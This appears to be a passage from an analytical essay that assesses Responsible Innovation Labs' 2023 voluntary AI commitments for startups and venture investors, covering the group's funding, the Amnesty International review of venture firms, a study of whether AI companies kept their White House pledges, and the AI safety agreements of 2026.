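Founders could also turn to investors that had not signed. Generative AI funding in the first half of 2023 was more than five times its 2022 level, according to Amnesty International USA, so sought-after founders had many investors to choose from. Lowenstein Sandler hoped that signatories would push the rest of the market to adopt similar rules, but the cancelled meetings suggest that competition could also discourage investors from adopting them. Signatories would have had the most influence over founders who had few other offers.

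### Investors writing their own rules

RIL reportedly aims to head off regulation from above. That aim isn't sinister, since industries often regulate themselves for this reason and sometimes do it well. But venture firms helped write these rules, each firm judges its own compliance, and firms stand to make money if the rules prevent stricter ones.

They could also use the Commitments to support requests to the government. Carlson asked the Senate for public spending on computing power, which would benefit many companies in General Catalyst's portfolio. He wrote that the firm didn't make "these asks" without offering "our own commitments and investments", then mentioned what it had outlined with Raimondo. General Catalyst was presenting the Commitments as its side of a bargain, and the Senate had no independent way to check whether the firm kept to it.

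The opponents had interests of their own. In December 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would donate to members of Congress who shared its views on technology. Axios remarked that venture capitalists in both camps have much the same incentives, and that taking a public position is always partly marketing to founders.

Investors know things about startups that regulators don't, so I wouldn't dismiss the Commitments because of who wrote them. But the conflict of interest is a reason to want an outside check, and it may help explain why so little in the text would oblige an investor to turn down a profitable deal.

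### The Amnesty review

*Silicon Shadows*, by Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (BHRRC), came out on 12 December 2023, four weeks after the launch. The researchers looked at the ten venture funds that had invested the most in generative AI companies and at the two most active accelerators, which give very young startups a little money and a few months of coaching. They reviewed what each firm had published about human rights, then sent detailed letters to its general counsel or another senior partner to check their findings.

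Three of the twelve firms mentioned a public commitment to considering responsible technology in their investments. Only one said it did human rights due diligence before investing, and only one mentioned an explicit commitment to human rights. One firm was helping its portfolio companies with responsible technology, and two more were preparing to do so.

Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* names twelve firms. Two of them, General Catalyst and Insight Partners, had signed RIL's Commitments. Bessemer had joined RIL's 2022 charter but isn't among the published signatories of the Commitments. The other nine were Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Tiger Global, Lightspeed, New Enterprise Associates, Founders Fund, Technology Crossover Ventures, Techstars and Y Combinator. The press named only some of the 35 investors that signed,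 so more of the twelve may have done so.

The review gives a useful but unflattering picture of the industry at about the time RIL launched. It can't show whether the Commitments worked. Four weeks is too short for a firm to change how it invests, and the researchers had probably gathered some of their evidence before the launch. They also applied a different standard, the UN's principles on business and human rights, so a firm could do everything RIL asked and still fall short. They studied policies and statements, which may be better or worse than what a firm does when deciding on a deal.

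The 2023 review also has no comparable earlier measurement. Amnesty reached a similar conclusion in July 2021, finding that the overwhelming majority of the world's largest venture firms lacked robust human rights checks, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But firms were selected by overall size for that study and by their investments in generative AI for the 2023 review, so the difference between the two results can't be attributed to anything RIL did.

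## What happened after the launch, 2024 to 2026

A year before it published the Commitments, RIL was nearly out of money. It ended 2022 with net assets of $57,946, enough for about five weeks at that year's rate of spending. Its income then grew quickly, according to the tax filings on ProPublica:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $614,060 | $289,216 | $324,844 |
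| 2022 | $353,253 | $620,151 | $57,946 |
| 2023 | $981,435 | $832,493 | $206,888 |
| 2024 | $2,490,600 | $1,136,191 | $1,561,297 |

Nearly all of this money came from donations, and RIL reported no income from services in any of the four years. By the end of 2024 it had enough in reserve for about sixteen months. As of January 2026 the 2024 filing was the latest in ProPublica's database, and RIL's return for 2025 wasn't due until that May.

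### Donors and leaders

The charity-data site Impala lists three donors to RIL for 2024: the Taneja Family Foundation, Melinda French Gates's Pivotal Philanthropies Foundation, and the Ford Foundation, which had also signed the Commitments. It lists the largest grant as more than $1 million but doesn't identify the donor. According to an AI-generated summary on the same page, no single funder provides half of RIL's revenue. If that's right, the grant was between $1 million and about $1.25 million, close to RIL's total spending that year.

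The MacArthur Foundation's own records list a $400,000 grant to RIL in 2023, spread over two years, for general operating support, which RIL could spend as it needed. The other three names come from Impala, not from the donors' records. Without amounts for them, it's impossible to tell how far RIL depends on Taneja's family. But large charitable foundations clearly matter to its budget, and RIL doesn't support itself on fees from the startups and funds it advises.

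Zieger earned $10,358 as executive director in 2021 and became president and secretary the next year. Jama Adams, the chief operating officer, was the best-paid person in 2023, at $205,910. Adams presumably ran RIL day to day until Gaurab Bansal became executive director that September. The working group had been meeting all summer by then, and the project was already well advanced. The 2024 filing doesn't list Adams among the officers and key employees. Bansal earned $260,000 that year, and staff pay made up almost half of RIL's spending.

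San Francisco State University's *2025 Responsible Innovation & Entrepreneurship Conference Speakers' Bios* describes Zieger as the former executive director. Bansal is the most recent known executive director and probably still holds the post.

In its filing for 2023, RIL described expanding the board as an opportunity. The 2024 filing still lists only the three founders as directors or board officers, none of them paid. Charity Navigator, which rates US charities, marks RIL down for having no audit oversight committee and no audited financial statements. These gaps are a little awkward for an organisation that asks startups with five employees to audit their products, but they aren't evidence of wrongdoing. The same ratings show no loans to officers and no diversion of assets.

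### What RIL did next

Cause IQ's *Program areas at Responsible Innovation Labs* reproduces RIL's description of its own work from that 2023 filing. In it, RIL acknowledged that it needed to "improve the metrics to determine our impact beyond the inputs", and gave the numbers of attendees and signatories and the size of investors' assets as examples of inputs. It also said it had to work out its business model and what it offered its audiences before asking industry for regular income.

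RIL gave no figures on whether companies and investors used its work in their decisions, which was the test Zieger had set in 2021. It did say that over 50 of the 100 or more organisations endorsing the Commitments were venture capital firms, so up to half of the endorsements came from organisations that don't make venture investments.

The Commitments also led to what RIL called a community of practice, in which venture investors learn from one another about responsible AI. RIL said that venture investors "rarely occupy the same learning environment together". The group may be more useful than the signatures, because an investor who wants to question a startup about its testing has to learn what a good answer looks like. But RIL gave no attendance figures and no example of a question an investor started asking because of the group.

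RIL also had some success in bringing limited partners together, after Zieger's earlier attempt to work through them had achieved little. It said it had shown it could convene limited partners managing more than $500 billion. Only part of that money goes into venture capital, and attending a meeting doesn't commit anyone to ask a fund about AI.

RIL had planned its annual summit for mid-November 2023, the same time as the launch. It postponed the event to 2024, partly to build up its reserves first. Bansal meanwhile began a "strategy sprint" (the filing's term) to find a financially viable set of programmes.

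After the launch, Responsible Innovation Labs published mostly on subjects other than AI safety. It lists an April 2024 elections playbook for startups, a December 2024 piece on what the US election result meant for startups, and "Growth, for Good", a June 2025 essay about founders and human flourishing. It lists no revised Protocol, although the models that startups build on had changed a great deal since 2023 and the fifth commitment is to make regular improvements.

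In October 2024 Bansal discussed regulation and the coming election on the podcast Tech Can't Save Us, in *US Election Special with Gaurab Bansal, Executive Director of Responsible Innovation Labs* (2024). According to its summary, he blamed the gap between principle and practice largely on complex regulation and constantly changing politics. Founders had given Zieger a rather different explanation in 2021, when they said they had no time for anything that wouldn't help them grow. Both explanations could be true, but simpler rules from Congress won't lead a startup to resume safety testing it dropped for lack of time.

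By 2025 RIL was presenting itself mainly as a source of help for founders. The Startups and Society Initiative, in the notice about joining forces with RIL, said it offered coaching, practical frameworks and a community, and was also building a consortium of startups to influence how technology shapes society. RIL's *AI Builders* invited founders and investors to a half-day symposium on 15 July 2025 for a private discussion of AI that affects how people work. Its September summit had a new name and tone. *EDGES by RIL* promised an invitation-only gathering with "unfiltered stories about hard decisions", and contrasted it with conferences designed to sell people things.

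RIL was still active in mid-2026, taking registrations for a San Francisco event on data centres and energy. Its *How We Build* described local opposition to data centres in 35 states and said the debate wasn't simply for or against AI.

RIL's mission statement also changed. In the version on MacArthur's grant page, RIL wanted responsibility to become "an essential mindset and operational norm" among fast-growing technology companies and their investors. The newer version, on Charity Navigator, omits investors and the word "responsibility". Its stated aim is to help "high-performing startups drive competitive advantage" while advancing human flourishing and avoiding harm.

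The change is understandable, since it is easier to persuade founders with a competitive advantage than with a duty. But the new wording relies even more on Taneja's claim that responsible companies do better, and it offers little to a founder who finds that the careful choice is unprofitable.

### Whether signatories changed their due diligence

No signatory appears to have publicly reported changing its due diligence because of the Commitments. Venture firms rarely describe how they decide on deals, so some may have changed theirs without reporting it.

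Radical Ventures, a signatory that invests only in AI, comes closest. *Underwriting Responsible AI*, by Morris and Rosenberg, describes a due diligence framework called Responsible AI for Startups, which the firm released for other investors to use. It covers social and ethical impact, regulatory compliance and technical risk. The investor lists what could go wrong, scores each risk by likelihood and severity, and considers what it would take to reduce it. This could affect the terms of a deal, for example by making sure the startup raises enough money to pay for testing.

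Such scoring provides a way to compare one risk with another, which the published accounts of RIL's Protocol lack. In the invented example of a tool that summarises patients' notes, a missing allergy would rank high even at a 2% error rate because the harm could be fatal. However, Radical doesn't treat any score as an automatic reason to refuse a deal. It wanted the framework to guide an investment committee's discussion and warned against using it as a checklist.

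Morris and Rosenberg mention that Radical signed RIL's Commitments and was collaborating with RIL, but they say the framework came from resources the firm already used internally. They credit the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, with helping to develop the framework. Radical is therefore good evidence that a venture firm can do this kind of due diligence, but not that RIL caused it. Firms that already took the subject seriously were presumably the most likely to sign.

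RIL has named one startup that used its material. In a 2024 session proposal for SOCAP, a conference on investing for social benefit, Adams said that Humanitas had implemented resources from RIL's framework and that its chief executive, Philip Chow, could describe what worked. Adams didn't say which resources the company had used or what it did differently as a result. Humanitas makes AI tools for charities, so it's a more favorable example than a startup selling software to screen job applicants.

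### Do AI companies keep voluntary promises?

There is much better evidence about the largest developers. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had made the White House's voluntary commitments by July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. A company got a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

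The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did best on promises that suited their business or required no effort. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps promote those models. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many received these automatically because they don't make models that produce either.

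The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right. The commitment has three indicators, so the companies could have earned 48 points in total. Eleven earned none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had the highest score, two points each, so Amazon and Google, the only others that scored, must have earned one each. That makes 8 points out of 48, or 17%.

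A company with a low score may still have kept its promise, since most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything and there are sensible reasons to keep security details private. High scorers might have acted the same way without the commitments, so the scores don't show whether the commitments changed anything. Wang and colleagues were also generous in places. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

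One company in the study, Inflection, is also a known RIL signatory. It scored 37%, by far the lowest of the seven developers that made the first White House promises in July 2023, and got no points for protecting model weights. But only Inflection and Google got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. Microsoft had hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, so the low score may reflect that upheaval more than the value of Inflection's signature.

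RIL's startups may keep a larger or smaller share of their promises than the large developers, which kept about half. A startup with five employees publishes very little, so this method could give it a low score even if it tested its product every week. Many startups rent their models and have no weights to protect. Startups also get less attention from journalists and researchers, so they have one less reason than large developers to keep their word. But a tool with one narrow use is far easier to test than a general-purpose model, and a startup's investors can ask to see results that it would never publish.

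The investors' own promises would be even harder to score. Whether a firm "encouraged" a startup to adopt the Protocol, or "considered" it before investing, depends on what was said in private meetings. Somebody would have to ask the signatories for records showing, for example, how many of their last twenty AI deals included a written forecast of the risks.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the companies making them, and let the public check the results, for instance through a report six months after signing. RIL did reasonably well at suiting its commitments to the signatories, since it wrote them for startups and wrote separate ones for investors. It did badly on the other two points, because "Ensure product safety" is no more precise than the White House's wording and RIL didn't require signatories to report anything.

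### A change of government and more investor guides

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, ending the federal policy that had accompanied RIL's launch. The companies' voluntary commitments survived because they had never depended on the order. RIL's didn't depend on it either, but the administration that had publicly supported them, and hoped they would serve as a bridge to regulation, had left office.

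Other groups kept writing guidance for investors. In December 2025 the Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people to have more control over their data, published a due diligence toolkit with two investor networks, ReframeVenture and ImpactVC. *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) describes the toolkit as giving venture firms questions suited to a startup's industry and stage. Many of the questions are about dependence on suppliers, such as whether a startup could keep control of its data and product if it had to change its model provider. This dependence matters commercially even to investors with no interest in ethics, so firms may be more willing to ask about it.

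Paul Fehlinger, who leads this work at the institute, was promoting a guide when he said that investors "urgently need guidance" on AI. But there would have been less demand for another guide if RIL's Protocol had become standard practice in the two years since its launch.

The Project Liberty Institute launched a global survey of how venture firms assess AI companies, with results planned for early 2026. Its questions about current due diligence resemble those RIL would need to ask its own signatories. But the survey went to members of responsible or impact investing networks, so their answers would probably make the industry as a whole look better than it is.

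### The agreements of 2026

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, after meeting with Trump. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the agreement followed a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and OpenAI was facing a class-action lawsuit over the incident. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, accept independent audits, and have an independent board committee review reports on their controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

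The Dumfries House Principles, launched on 4 December 2026, are broader. They grew out of a meeting King Charles held in Scotland that September, and they call for AI to serve people and the environment, for prudence with frontier AI, and for human accountability. The Ditchley Foundation, the charity that organised the drafting, said in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that they weren't meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

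Accounts differ on whether anyone signed the principles, so "participants" is a safer word than "signatories". LaCasse, citing the BBC in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation says only that people from these companies and others took part, and Faisal (2026) reports in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the principles have no list of signatories.

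| Agreement | Who agreed to it | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RIL's Commitments, 2023 | Over 100 organisations, more than 50 of them venture capital firms | None |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Six large technology companies | Independent audits, plus review by a board committee |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | People from large AI companies took part; no list of signatories | None announced |

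None of the six companies in the Joint Commitment is known to have signed RIL's Commitments. Their agreement is stronger than RIL's on the point RIL's critics cared about most, because it calls for audits by someone outside the company. In its 2023 plan, RIL described the future Protocol as an "accountability mechanism" for startups and investors, but the finished version made no one responsible for holding them to account. How useful the new audits are will depend on who carries them out and whether the public sees the results.

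These audits will do little for the startups RIL had in mind. An auditor who examines a large developer's model for dangerous capabilities has no reason to count how many allergies the model omits when a five-person company uses it to summarise patients' notes. The startup still has to run that test itself, and its investors have to decide whether to ask for the result.
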